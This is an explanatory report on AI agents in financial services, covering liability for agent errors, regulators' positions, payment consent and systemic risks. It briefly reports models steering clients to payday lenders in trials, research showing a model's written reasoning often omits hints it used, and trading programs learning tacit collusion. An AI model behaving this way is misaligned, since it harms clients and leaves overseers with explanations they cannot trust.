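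In July 2025, Lo predicted that language models would be technically able to make real investment decisions for clients within five years, according to InvestmentNews' *MIT’s Andrew Lo sees AI ready to run your money* (2025). He thought they could meet the fiduciary standard with the right guardrails. He has since described current systems as unsuited to advising people, and MIT News reports that he aims to build an AI adviser that is "a true fiduciary". He therefore objects to present systems and the lack of consequences, not to the idea of an automated fiduciary.

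ImpactAlpha's *Fiduciary duty in the age of AI* takes the opposing view, that the duty is about trust and that human judgement is central to it. It argues that AI can calculate probabilities but cannot hear hesitation in a client's voice or understand why she fears selling a share that is part of her identity. The point about emotion is weaker than it sounds, because Lo has described a chatbot that responded to a worried investor with empathy before giving any advice, and many human advisers communicate with clients mostly by email.

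A better reason to involve a person is that some advice requires deciding what the client should want help with. If a client says she will retire next year because her husband is ill, the right response may be to delay any trade and ask about care costs. A good agent might do this, but tests on past files would provide little evidence of whether it would, because each such case is different. The wealth manager could let the agent handle routine rebalancing and require an adviser to speak to any client whose plans have changed. That would meet the duty of care on either view, though it would be slower than using the agent alone.

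Human judgement is also supposed to protect loyalty to clients, because an employee can object when a firm tells her to sell something harmful. The models that promoted payday lenders in almost every trial provided no effective check of this kind. But an employee's objection can also fail, as it did when AXA Rosenberg's co-founder overruled the employee who wanted to fix an error in the firm's model. A firm that wants protection from its own bad instructions needs someone outside the business line who tests the agent's advice for bias and has the power to switch the agent off.

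## Who answers when an agent causes a loss?

The firm that uses an agent normally has to compensate the client, and may then try to recover the money from a software supplier or an insurer. Regulators can also penalise the firm and, in some cases, the managers in charge. An agent has no money and no legal personality, so every claim is against a company or a person.

Suppose a client tells her wealth manager by phone that she will retire next year, but the firm's AI agent records the date as five years away. The agent recommends leaving her £400,000 portfolio unchanged, and an adviser approves this along with 30 other recommendations. The firm should have moved £52,000 of her shares into bonds. Shares then fall by 20% while bonds hold their value, so the mistake costs her £52,000 × 20% = £10,400. The table shows how that loss passes between the parties under UK law.

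| Who may have to answer | What somebody has to prove | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | The advice was unsuitable and caused the loss | The phone note, the date the agent stored, the recommendation |
| Adviser | She checked the recommendation carelessly | How long she took and which documents she opened |
| Senior manager | The firm broke a rule in her area and she did not take reasonable steps | The error reports she received and what she did about them |
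| Software supplier | It broke the contract | Version numbers, release notes, test results |
| Model developer | It owed the firm a duty although they had no contract | Tests that separate the model's faults from the supplier's |
| Insurer | The policy covers the loss (the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies) | Evidence of whether the agent or the adviser caused the loss |

### The client's claim against the firm

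The client does not need to know how the agent works. If the firm rejects her complaint, or fails to answer it within eight weeks, she can take it free of charge to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides what is fair and reasonable. In court she would have to show that the advice was unsuitable and that she would have accepted suitable advice. The firm could rerun her file with the correct date to see what the agent would have recommended, but it might still argue that she would have kept her shares.

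A Canadian tribunal dealt with a comparable claim in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. Another page of the same website ruled this out. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

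The ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal and binds no other court, and it concerned a chatbot that only gave information. Still, if a company is responsible for what its software tells customers, it could hardly avoid responsibility for a trade that its software places. But the tribunal held Air Canada liable because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and did not make it liable for every error. A wealth manager with good test results might therefore argue that it took such care and that the client's case was a rare failure.

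European data protection authorities have also rejected autonomy as an excuse. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe how the Dutch tax authority defended a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters by arguing that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority replied that an organisation takes on responsibility when it deploys such a system and uses its output. The system was not an agent, but an agent's owner might try the same defence.

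No court or regulator appears to have published a decision in 2026 about a loss caused by a financial firm's AI agent. There may have been complaints or private settlements, which do not have to be made public. The UK's official position comes from *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The forum brings together the FCA and the regulators for competition, data protection and communications. According to Legal 500, the four regulators hold that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. The competition regulator, the CMA, adds in guidance that using an outside supplier does not transfer that responsibility.

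A breach of consumer law can cost far more than one client's compensation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *CMA Focus On Agentic AI And Impact On Consumers* (2026) notes that the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its global annual turnover, whether a person or an AI agent dealt with the customer.

### The people who approve the work

The client will rarely sue the adviser, because her employer is liable for mistakes she makes at work and has more money. She still has to answer to her employer and her regulator. If she approved 31 recommendations in two minutes, about four seconds each, the log is strong evidence against her, and also evidence against the firm if it gave her 4,000 to approve.

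The leading English case on unchecked AI material, *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), concerns lawyers. A barrister's court document cited five cases that did not exist. The High Court heard the case together with a claim against Qatar National Bank, in which 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The solicitor in that claim had relied on his client's research. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, and it referred the lawyers involved to their regulators.

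The judges also wanted heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to ensure that everyone checks such material, and warned that courts would ask at future hearings whether they had. So a law partner whose agent prepares 400 filings a day needs somebody to check each one, and has to show that she gave them time to do it. She would probably have to slow the agent down.

### What a senior manager has to do

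Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager of a bank, insurer or investment firm has defined responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can penalise her personally, but it must prove she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent or stop the breach. The client's £10,400 loss therefore does not by itself make the manager liable. The FCA has also said it will not judge managers with hindsight.

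A case about an ordinary IT project shows how this test works when a manager depends on a supplier. In 2018 the UK bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed its main IT supplier properly, including its checks on whether the supplier was ready. The PRA did not fault him for missing a bug, and he could not have inspected every line of code.

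The FCA took a similar approach to agents in its statement of 24 November 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*, the FCA expects firms to show that they understand how autonomous their systems are, the risks they create and the controls needed "in real time and in stress situations". Managers responsible for a part of the business that uses AI must take reasonable steps to understand the risks, provide effective oversight and arrange for staff to escalate problems. The FCA can fine firms, ban individuals from regulated work and prosecute.

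National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that some firms in the FCA's October examples deployed AI tools before deciding who would govern them, which left no clear route for challenging a decision when risks emerged. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to be ready to explain who oversees each model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying it.

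A manager can do this without reading 4,000 recommendations a day. She can decide which tasks the agent may do, how many it may do each day and what would make her stop it, and she can ask for error rates from a random sample of its work. If the sampled error rate for pension files rises from 0.5% to 2% in March, and she sends those files back to advisers until staff find the cause, she has a good defence even if some clients had already lost money. Her defence is poor if her monthly report shows only that advisers approved 98% of recommendations, because she could not have detected a problem from that figure.

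No published penalty against a senior manager seems to involve an AI agent. The boundary will probably become clearer only through enforcement cases, and the first managers to face them will have had no official error rate or sample size to follow.

### Failure to supervise in the United States

US securities law lets the SEC penalise brokers, investment advisers and individual supervisors who fail to reasonably supervise someone who breaks that law. A supervisor has a defence if the firm had procedures that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation "insofar as practicable", and if she carried out her own duties and had no good reason to think that others were ignoring those procedures.

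The word "practicable" may help a supervisor who could not check every action. The SEC could reply that the firm made full checking impracticable by giving the agent so much work. That reply is persuasive if the firm could have grown more slowly, but less so if a fault appeared suddenly in work the firm had tested well.

The law is also awkward to apply to agents because it concerns the supervision of "another person" who commits a violation, and an agent is not a legal person. The SEC would probably need to identify an employee who broke the law or charge the firm under a different rule, such as one on compliance procedures or market access.

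In January 2025 the hedge fund manager Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC found that the firm had taken more than four years to address known weaknesses in its investment models. It also charged the firm with failing to supervise an employee who had made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. Because that charge concerned the supervision of an employee, the SEC would have had to frame it differently if an agent had made the changes by itself.

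### Passing the loss to suppliers

A wealth manager that compensates its clients may try to recover the money from the company that supplied the agent. The wealth manager has to show that the supplier broke a promise in the contract, such as a promise to test each update before release. The supplier may reply that the wealth manager's instructions or poor client records caused the error.

Even a successful claim against the supplier may recover little. Suppose the agent misreads the same kind of phone note for 900 clients, who lose £10,400 each on average, or £9.36 million in total. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at £500,000, the firm must cover the remaining £8.86 million.

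The contract also determines who controls changes to the agent. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) warns that a general right to update the service can give a supplier wide discretion over changes that affect the customer's legal duties. It recommends that the contract define what the agent may initially do and how the parties will assess and approve additions. A wealth manager could then accept an update that helps the agent read phone notes faster but refuse one that lets it act on them without approval.

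Some large companies forbid their suppliers to use agents at all. Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI* (2026) calls such bans almost standard and criticises them for treating all agents alike. A ban that stops an accountant's agent from reading a bank's confidential files also stops it from scheduling the accountant's meetings.

The model developer is harder to hold liable because it usually has a contract with the supplier but not with the wealth manager. English courts seldom allow a negligence claim for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on responsibility towards the claimant. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, cover software but compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for unsuitable investments.

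Reed and colleagues give three reasons a firm may not know about a risk that a supplier or developer created. That company may keep the risk confidential, may not have noticed it, or may have built a component that causes trouble only in combination with another company's. In the last case, every company in the chain could show that its own work was reasonable.

### What the insurer pays

Professional indemnity insurance covers firms against claims for negligent advice. If the wealth manager's policy pays up to £5 million after the firm has paid the first £1 million, the insurer pays £5 million of the remaining £8.86 million and the firm pays the other £3.86 million. If the policy excludes losses from AI, the firm pays the whole loss. Its clients have the same right to compensation either way, but the firm may not have the money to pay them.

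In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims. One of them, WR Berkley, proposed wording that would exclude claims involving any actual or alleged use of AI. Read literally, that wording could exclude a claim over a decision an adviser made herself, even if AI only corrected the spelling in her file. Other insurers have started to sell cover for AI errors, so the risk may move to specialists.

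A firm can also lose cover by saying too little when it buys the policy. UK law requires a business to disclose the facts that would influence an insurer. If a firm carelessly fails to mention its agents and the insurer would have charged more, the insurer may cut the payment in proportion:

payment = normal payment × premium charged ÷ premium it would have charged

If a firm's premium was £100,000 but should have been £160,000, the insurer pays £3.1 million instead of £5 million. According to Mondaq, the FCA recommends that firms consider cyber insurance, which can help after an attack but usually doesn't cover unsuitable advice. No policy pays FCA fines, because FCA rules forbid firms from insuring against them.

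A firm's claims against its software supplier and its insurer can conflict. To recover from the supplier, the firm needs to show that the software caused the loss. If its insurance policy excludes AI, it would rather show that the adviser caused it. The supplier and the insurer can both ask for the same log.

### Why the agent's explanation may not settle the cause

In the client's case, the agent's log might contain the line "Client retires in five years, so the current allocation is suitable." This suggests that the wrong date caused the error, but doesn't prove it. Even with the right date, the agent might have left the shares alone because the client had ticked "high risk" on a form ten years earlier. Reed and colleagues point out that a language model asked for its reasons produces a plausible explanation that may not be true.

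In 2025, researchers at Anthropic slipped hints about the answers into questions to test whether models would mention them in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only about a quarter of the time on average. Newer models may differ, and the questions were not about finance, but the result is a good reason not to treat an agent's written rationale as proof of how it reached a decision.

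The firm could get better evidence by running the client's file 100 times as it was and 100 times with the date corrected. If the agent recommends selling shares in 8 of the original runs and 94 of the corrected ones, the wrong date was very probably the cause. If the figures are 8 and 12, the firm has to look for another cause, perhaps the old form.

The firm can do this only if it has kept the file, its instructions and access to the same version of the model. A supplier may withdraw that version long before the client complains. A contract that guarantees access for several years would therefore help any party that was not at fault.

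### When the customer's own agent gives the instruction

Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the UK on 24 November 2026, the same day as the FCA's statement. Meta says Muse can renew car insurance, chase refunds and make purchases, according to CNA's *AI financial services trigger regulation warning from UK watchdog*. If such an agent makes a bad payment, the bank may have followed the agent's instructions exactly. The dispute is then about whether the customer asked for the payment.

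The Paypers reports that the FCA wants firms to work out how they will recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help. Firms should also consider whether to accept payment instructions from agents at all, and what liability they would take on if they do. A bank could, for example, let a customer register her agent and permit it to pay up to £500 a month to companies she already uses. The bank would then have a record that she approved these terms, which is much better evidence than a password that an agent typed in.

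Gong lists what a market would need to establish once agents can pay: who authorised the action, what mandate limited it, which counterparty the agent chose, whether the service arrived, and how to reconstruct events afterwards. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes a DRCF report which finds that responsibility is harder to settle when several agents take part in one purchase. Some of the report's respondents called for traceable logs.

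UK payment law depends heavily on consent. If a customer did not authorise a payment, her bank generally has to refund it by the end of the next business day, unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The bank has to prove that she authorised it, and a record of correct credentials is not necessarily enough. These rules work well when a thief uses her card, but they are harder to apply when she told her agent to "put £10,000 wherever it earns the most" and it chose an account that locks the money away for three years. Her general instruction may not count as authorising that particular payment.

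If the agent supplies the wrong account number and the bank sends the payment there, the bank has generally executed the payment correctly. The bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the money, but it does not have to replace it.

Fraud may expose the largest gap. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most consumers whom fraudsters trick into sending money from one UK account to another, up to £85,000 per claim. The scheme was written for cases in which the fraudster deceives a person. If a fake savings website deceives the agent and the customer never sees it, her bank might say that her general instruction authorised the payment, so the refund rules for unauthorised payments do not apply. It might also say that nobody deceived her, so the fraud scheme does not apply either. An ombudsman might well find this unfair, but no published decision appears to settle the point.

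Reed and colleagues describe a United Nations model law that makes the user of an automated contracting system responsible for its transactions unless the other party knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. The model law has no force in a country until that country adopts it. If the same rule were applied to payments, a customer would bear the loss from an agent's ordinary poor choice, but the bank might bear it if it let the agent empty the customer's account at 3 a.m. to pay a new payee.

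The FCA said in March 2026 that it would consider whether payment rules need to change for agents, according to Payment Expert's *FCA eyes rule change as agentic AI comes to payments* (2026). Until those rules change, redress from the agent's provider depends partly on whether the provider needs FCA authorisation. If it does not, the customer may have no ombudsman and must rely on consumer law and the provider's terms. Legal 500 reports that Meta amended its consumer terms for Muse after discussions with the CMA.

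One fraud can also fall under several authorities. In Ashurst's example, a payment agent that commits fraud with personal data on a streaming service could concern all four DRCF members. Customers seem aware that delegation is risky. In a survey that Lewis Silkin cites, 66% trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order.

### Responsibility without control

A senior manager may have to answer for an agent when she can neither predict its actions nor inspect the model it runs on. Reed and colleagues argue that this undermines an assumption behind current regulation that the responsible person knows the risks and can control them. If she lacks both knowledge and control, she is responsible in name only, and penalizing her does little to protect future clients.

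Regulation may discourage firms from learning about their agents' mistakes. Reed and colleagues point out that close monitoring produces evidence that a firm knew about a fault, while a firm that monitors little can claim ignorance. They would keep the agent's user primarily responsible but also hold developers and suppliers to account according to what they knew and could have prevented. Microsoft helped fund the research, though the proposal would add to the duties of companies like it.

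The opposing argument is that the firm had control when it decided to delegate. Suppose the agent saves the wealth manager £15 per recommendation, gets 0.5% of them wrong, and each error costs a client £10,400 on average. The expected harm per recommendation is

0.005 × £10,400 = £52

A firm that has to pay for all of this harm will not delegate the task until the error rate falls below about 0.14%, or it will restrict the agent to changes where mistakes cause only small losses. It can make this calculation by measuring the results, without understanding the model. Strict responsibility also gives the firm a reason to demand better information from suppliers, because it pays for the losses that result from not having that information.

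This argument depends on clients noticing their losses. If only one in ten complains and the firm compensates nobody else, its expected cost falls to £5.20 and delegation becomes profitable, although the harm still exceeds the saving. Clients can easily overlook a misread retirement date because they may blame the market for the loss. Strict responsibility therefore needs to include a duty to search for affected clients, and regulators would have to check that firms do so.

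The argument is also stronger for firms than for individuals. A firm can set aside money for errors that nobody could have prevented, but a manager who faces a ban for such an error may refuse the job. The reasonable-steps test accounts for this because it depends on what she could have done.

The test works only if the manager had real choices. If she could have refused the supplier's last update, halved the agent's daily volume or switched it off, it is fair to ask why she did not. But if the firm had dismissed the staff who could take over the agent's work, she could hardly have switched it off. The executive who cut those staff then had more control over the client's loss than she did, and the firm's record of responsibilities should name that executive too.

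## Could many agents acting at once destabilise markets or banks?

Many agents acting at once could deepen a market fall or speed up a bank run, though no official investigation appears to have blamed AI agents for either. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole UK financial system, sees this danger even where each system works as intended. A wealth manager that tests whether selling shares suits a client still can't test how many other firms will sell the same shares that morning.

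### When similar models sell together

Suppose ten wealth managers each use an agent that sells £100 million of shares once the market has fallen 5% from its peak, to protect clients who are close to retirement. Each sale lowers prices by 0.3%, so if all ten firms sell, prices drop by another 3%, and agents elsewhere with limits of 7% or 8% start selling too. If the ten firms had instead set their limits one percentage point apart, from 5% to 14%, the first sale would have taken the fall to 5.3% and no other agent would have reacted.

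Each firm has good reason to sell early because the first sellers get the best prices. A firm that held back to protect the market would leave its own clients worse off if the others sold anyway.

EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports on a speech that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave in Milan on 16 November 2026. Barr was concerned about traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data. If those models interpret a piece of news in the same way, their users may all trade in the same direction at once and cause large price swings, even without any agreement between their firms.

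People and older software also sell at the same time. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) notes that many hedge funds use borrowed money to follow similar strategies in government bonds. The Bank's market contacts suggest that hedge funds cutting their borrowing contributed to a recent rise in French bond yields, although this had little effect on other markets. The problem therefore already exists, and the open question is how much agents would add to it.

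The best official evidence on speed is a September 2010 report by the staff of two US regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. It covers the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The crash began in S&P 500 futures, contracts that let investors bet on or insure against moves in large US companies' shares.

| Time on 6 May 2010 | What happened |
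|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A fund manager's program starts to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, which had bought some of the contracts, start to sell them too |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders buy and sell more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses trading in the contracts for five seconds |
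| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price of the contracts starts to recover |
| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are trading at sensible prices again |

The fund manager's program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When other traders rapidly resold the contracts, volume rose, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours. Many buyers of individual shares withdrew, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below their level moments before. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

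An agent could get into the same loop if it reacted to a signal that its own trades strengthened. But the program ignored prices because its rules did not include them, while an agent that reads the news might stop and ask a trader. Agents built on language models also usually take seconds or minutes to make a decision, so they are more likely to cause trouble over an afternoon than in 14 seconds.

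### When savers' agents move deposits

A personal agent could check interest rates every night and move its owner's savings to whichever bank pays the most. Most people don't bother, and banks profit from this. If a bank pays 1% on £10 billion of deposits when it would have to pay 4% to attract new money, it saves £300 million a year. If agents moved the money, savers would gain what the bank lost, so behaviour that worries a central bank could be good for consumers.

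A bank can run short of cash when many agents withdraw deposits in a short time. Suppose a bank has £10 billion in deposits, keeps £2 billion of that in cash and has put the rest into loans and long-term bonds. If agents control 10% of the deposits and withdraw them all, the bank can pay out the £1 billion. If they control 30%, it needs £3 billion, so it has to raise another £1 billion by borrowing or by selling bonds, perhaps at a loss. News of a loss then gives the remaining customers, and their agents, a reason to withdraw their money too.

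According to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026), Barr said in his speech that until now a customer had to order each transfer, but an agent could spot a better rate or a sign of trouble and move the money immediately. If many customers had similar agents, a run could unfold in minutes, before the bank could raise cash or regulators could step in.

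The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank, which Barr led, shows how fast a run can be without AI agents. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of bonds and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. The two amounts came to about 85% of its deposits. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

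Customers withdrew $19 billion from Washington Mutual over 16 days before it failed in 2008. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew money more than 30 times as fast on 9 March. The bank could not borrow enough from the Federal Reserve in time, partly because it had not set aside enough bonds as security and had not tested the borrowing process. A bank facing a run by agents would have even less time to borrow.

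Ordinary savers have much less reason to run than Silicon Valley Bank's customers did. About 94% of that bank's deposits were above the insurance limit, and many of its customers were technology companies with the same investors, who urged them to withdraw their money. Most households have less in the bank than the insurance limit, which in the UK is £120,000 per person at each bank, so they would get their money back if the bank failed. But an agent told to "keep my savings safe" might move them anyway, because changing banks takes an agent almost no effort.

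UK banks can send payments at any hour, so agents could also keep withdrawing deposits over a weekend while officials look for a buyer for the bank. The Bank of England, for example, arranged the sale of Silicon Valley Bank's UK arm to HSBC for £1 over the weekend of 11 and 12 March 2023.

*AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reports that technical hurdles and customers' inertia make it unlikely that agents will empty banks soon. There is evidence for both obstacles. Only 13% of UK consumers said they would give AI real-time access to their financial data, and Business Quarter reports that some institutions restrict outside agents' access to customer accounts. Inertia is the less reliable obstacle, because someone who never gets round to changing banks may install an agent to do it, which would require overcoming that inertia only once.

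Barr said large banks had already found agents attempting transactions in customers' accounts, and that the banks had no way to confirm that the agent was genuine or that the customer had agreed. He named no banks and gave no figures, so the speech is evidence that this happens but not of how often.

### When many firms depend on one supplier

If ten banks rely on AI suppliers that each fail on 1% of days, the banks lose an average of one bank-day of service every ten days, whether they share one supplier or each use a different one. But if they share a supplier, all ten fail on the same day, whereas with separate suppliers, nine will usually be working when one is not. Customers of those nine banks can still receive payments, and the banks can take on urgent business from the one that failed.

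Switching to a competitor may not help much when a large supplier fails. Suppose one supplier serves 60% of firms and two others serve 20% each. If the largest fails and its customers split evenly between the other two, each must serve 50% of firms, two and a half times its normal load. They may slow down or fail as well.

A faulty update can do more harm than an outage, because the agents keep acting. If a supplier's new version treats "may retire next year" as "will retire next year", agents at dozens of wealth managers could sell shares for the wrong clients in the same week. No single firm would see anything unusual in the market, and each might assume its own instructions were at fault.

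Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank cited recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason for firms not to rely on one provider of critical software. The best-known precedent is a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. These cases show how many organisations one supplier can affect, but not what happens when the affected software has the authority to trade or pay.

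### The Nagaraj and Lee model

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* analyses these dangers mathematically. Nagaraj and Lee start from the usual assumption that problems at one institution mostly have causes specific to it, so the rest of the financial system can absorb them. This assumption fails if many agents share a model, because a fault in that model affects them all at once.

They then describe how trouble spreads over time with a *self-exciting process*, in which each event makes further events more likely. Seismologists use the same kind of process for earthquakes and their aftershocks. Suppose that each sale by an agent triggers an average of *n* further sales by other agents. One sale caused by outside news leads to *n* sales, which lead to *n*² more, and so on. As long as *n* is below 1, the total is

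1 + *n* + *n*² + *n*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *n*)

The news therefore causes two sales in total when *n* is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9 and 20 when it is 0.95, so a small increase in how strongly agents react can double the size of a sell-off. The same arithmetic applies to errors that agents pass to one another inside a firm, and in both cases the chain has no natural end once *n* reaches 1, but in a sell-off every sale may be correct.

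The flash crash shows where an *n* might come from. If each contract the program sold changed hands five times in the next minute, trading volume would rise by five contracts, and the program would sell 9% of that, or another 0.45 of a contract. Because the program had a fixed total to sell, this feedback made it sell faster but didn't increase the total. Ten programs without a fixed total could have caused a larger fall in prices through the same feedback.

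Links between groups of agents can matter more than reactions within each group. Suppose that trading agents and savers' agents each have an *n* of 0.5 in isolation, so that one shock causes two actions. If each action also triggers 0.4 actions in the other group, because falling share prices worry savers and withdrawals worry traders, then each action leads to 0.9 others and one shock causes ten actions. An authority that examined only the stock market or only bank deposits would measure 0.5 and see little danger.

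Faster agents don't necessarily make the final loss larger, but they leave officials less time to prevent it. When *n* is 0.9, it takes about 21 rounds of reactions to reach 90% of the total. If each round takes a day, because people read the news in the evening and act the next morning, officials have about three weeks to respond, compared with about 21 minutes if each round takes a minute.

All of this is theory, and Nagaraj and Lee say the main problem they leave unsolved is fitting the model to real data. The self-exciting process also assumes that reactions follow a stable average, but real traders may start buying once prices look cheap, which would lower *n* during a fall.

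Two studies of price changes in S&P 500 futures, neither involving AI agents, show how hard *n* would be to measure. Vladimir Filimonov and Didier Sornette (2012) estimated that it rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to at least 0.7 from 2007 onwards. Stephen Hardiman, Nicolas Bercot and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud (2013) used a different method and found a value close to 1 throughout. A value of 0.7 would mean that one outside shock causes about three price changes, while a value close to 1 could mean a hundred.

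Nagaraj and Lee also consider deliberate attacks. If many firms use one model, a criminal who finds a way to trick it can use the same trick on all of them, so the potential gain grows with the number of firms while the cost of the attack may stay the same. A firm that pays for a different model also protects other firms, but it bears the whole cost itself, so it will tend to spend too little on this protection.

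Gong reaches a related conclusion using a model in which the danger depends less on how intelligent the agents are than on how varied they are, how tightly their decisions connect to execution, how many share the same infrastructure and how much supervisors can see. He has not tested the full model on data either. But it explains why better AI models might not make markets safer, since a more accurate one may attract more users and so reduce the variety among agents.

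### What experiments have found

Experiments conflict on whether AI traders would follow one another. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Anne Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, 2025) found that language models herd less than people. Its experiment copied a classic one by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino, whose subjects were finance professionals in London.

Each trader in turn receives a private hint, right more often than wrong, about whether a share is valuable or worthless. The trader also sees the current price and the earlier trades, then buys, sells or does nothing. In the basic version, the price already reflects those trades, so the rational choice is to follow the hint and ignore what earlier traders did.

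The language models made the rational choice between 61% and 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the human professionals. This suggests that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles caused by people copying each other. But Hansen and Lee also got the models to herd by telling them to maximise profit in a version of the experiment where following others was profitable. Such herding can destabilise the market even though it is rational for each trader.

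In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025) studied simple trading programs rather than language models. The programs learned by trial and error which trades made money, trading repeatedly in a simulated market alongside investors who bought and sold for unrelated reasons. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

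The measure of collusion compares the programs' profits with two benchmarks:

collusion = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. For example, if competing traders would earn £100 and a cartel £150, traders who earned £130 would score 0.6. The programs learned two ways to earn profits well above the competitive level. In quiet markets, they learned to trade gently, detect aggressive trading by other programs from the price, and punish it. In noisy markets, they learned from a few unlucky losses to avoid aggressive trading altogether, so they all became too cautious in the same way. Both patterns made prices less informative and trading more expensive for everyone else.

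In Milan, Barr cited research of this kind. Its relevance to today's agents is uncertain, because a language model that writes a trading plan does not learn from millions of practice trades in the market it is planning for. The research would become more relevant if firms trained their agents to maximise trading profits.

In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Alejandro Lopez-Lira (2025) put language models into a simulated market for a dividend-paying share. Some had instructions to buy when the price was below the share's estimated value, others to follow trends or to offer prices to both buyers and sellers. The models followed their instructions even when this lost them money. Prices moved towards the share's value or formed bubbles, depending on the mix of instructions. Lopez-Lira warns that agents built on similar models might respond to the same conditions in the same way.

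The studies disagree partly because they examine different reasons why agents might trade the same way. Hansen and Lee test whether traders copy each other. Suppose 100 agents use the same model to read the same gloomy report from a bank, and each ignores the other 99 and sells. This would not count as herding in the experiment, but the market would still receive 100 orders to sell. The traders in the experiment also get separate private hints, which may differ and so lead them to trade differently. Agents that read the same public news don't have that protection.

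Agents' collective behaviour also depends on the instructions and goals they are given. Models told to follow trends join the crowd, while those told to follow their own information resist it. Programs rewarded for profit may learn to cooperate with each other. A wealth manager that tells its agent to "limit losses" might therefore influence the agent's behaviour in a falling market more than the model's developer does. If many firms copied the same wording from a consultant, their agents could sell at the same time even if they were built on different models.

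The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, is preparing an experiment with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank that could separate these causes. Its *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The experiment is meant to show how the language models interpret information, divide money among investments and respond to limits, and what makes their decisions more or less alike.

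The project's poster, BIS's *Project Logos*, adds that the researchers will study whether agents amplify stress and test ways of changing their behaviour. The BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and has not announced results. Even good results will need careful interpretation, because they will depend on the simulation's assumptions about how far each sale moves the price. If the simulation understates these moves, agents will look harmless however similar they are.

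### How close the danger is

In November the Bank of England's committee judged that agents still have only a limited role in the functions the financial system depends on most, according to Business Quarter. The committee wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. Its judgement fits the October survey, in which about two of 105 firms reported agents with broad autonomy.

The danger could grow even if that number stayed the same. If a thousand traders each ask the same model whether to sell and then place the orders themselves, the survey would count a thousand human decisions. The traders can reject the model's advice, which adds some variety to their decisions, but less if they usually accept it. The same applies to savers who ask a chatbot which bank is safe.

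The Bank of England also says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. It connects AI's growing abilities with greater cyber and operational risks, and with closer links between firms that use the same technologies and providers. According to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, 87% of the contacts the US Federal Reserve surveyed for its November report named AI as a salient risk. That figure is weak evidence about agents, because many of those contacts were worried about cyberattacks, AI companies' debts or a fall in those companies' share prices.

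### Halting the whole market

Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, raised the idea of using simulations to explore circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. US stock exchanges already have simpler circuit breakers. They halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%.

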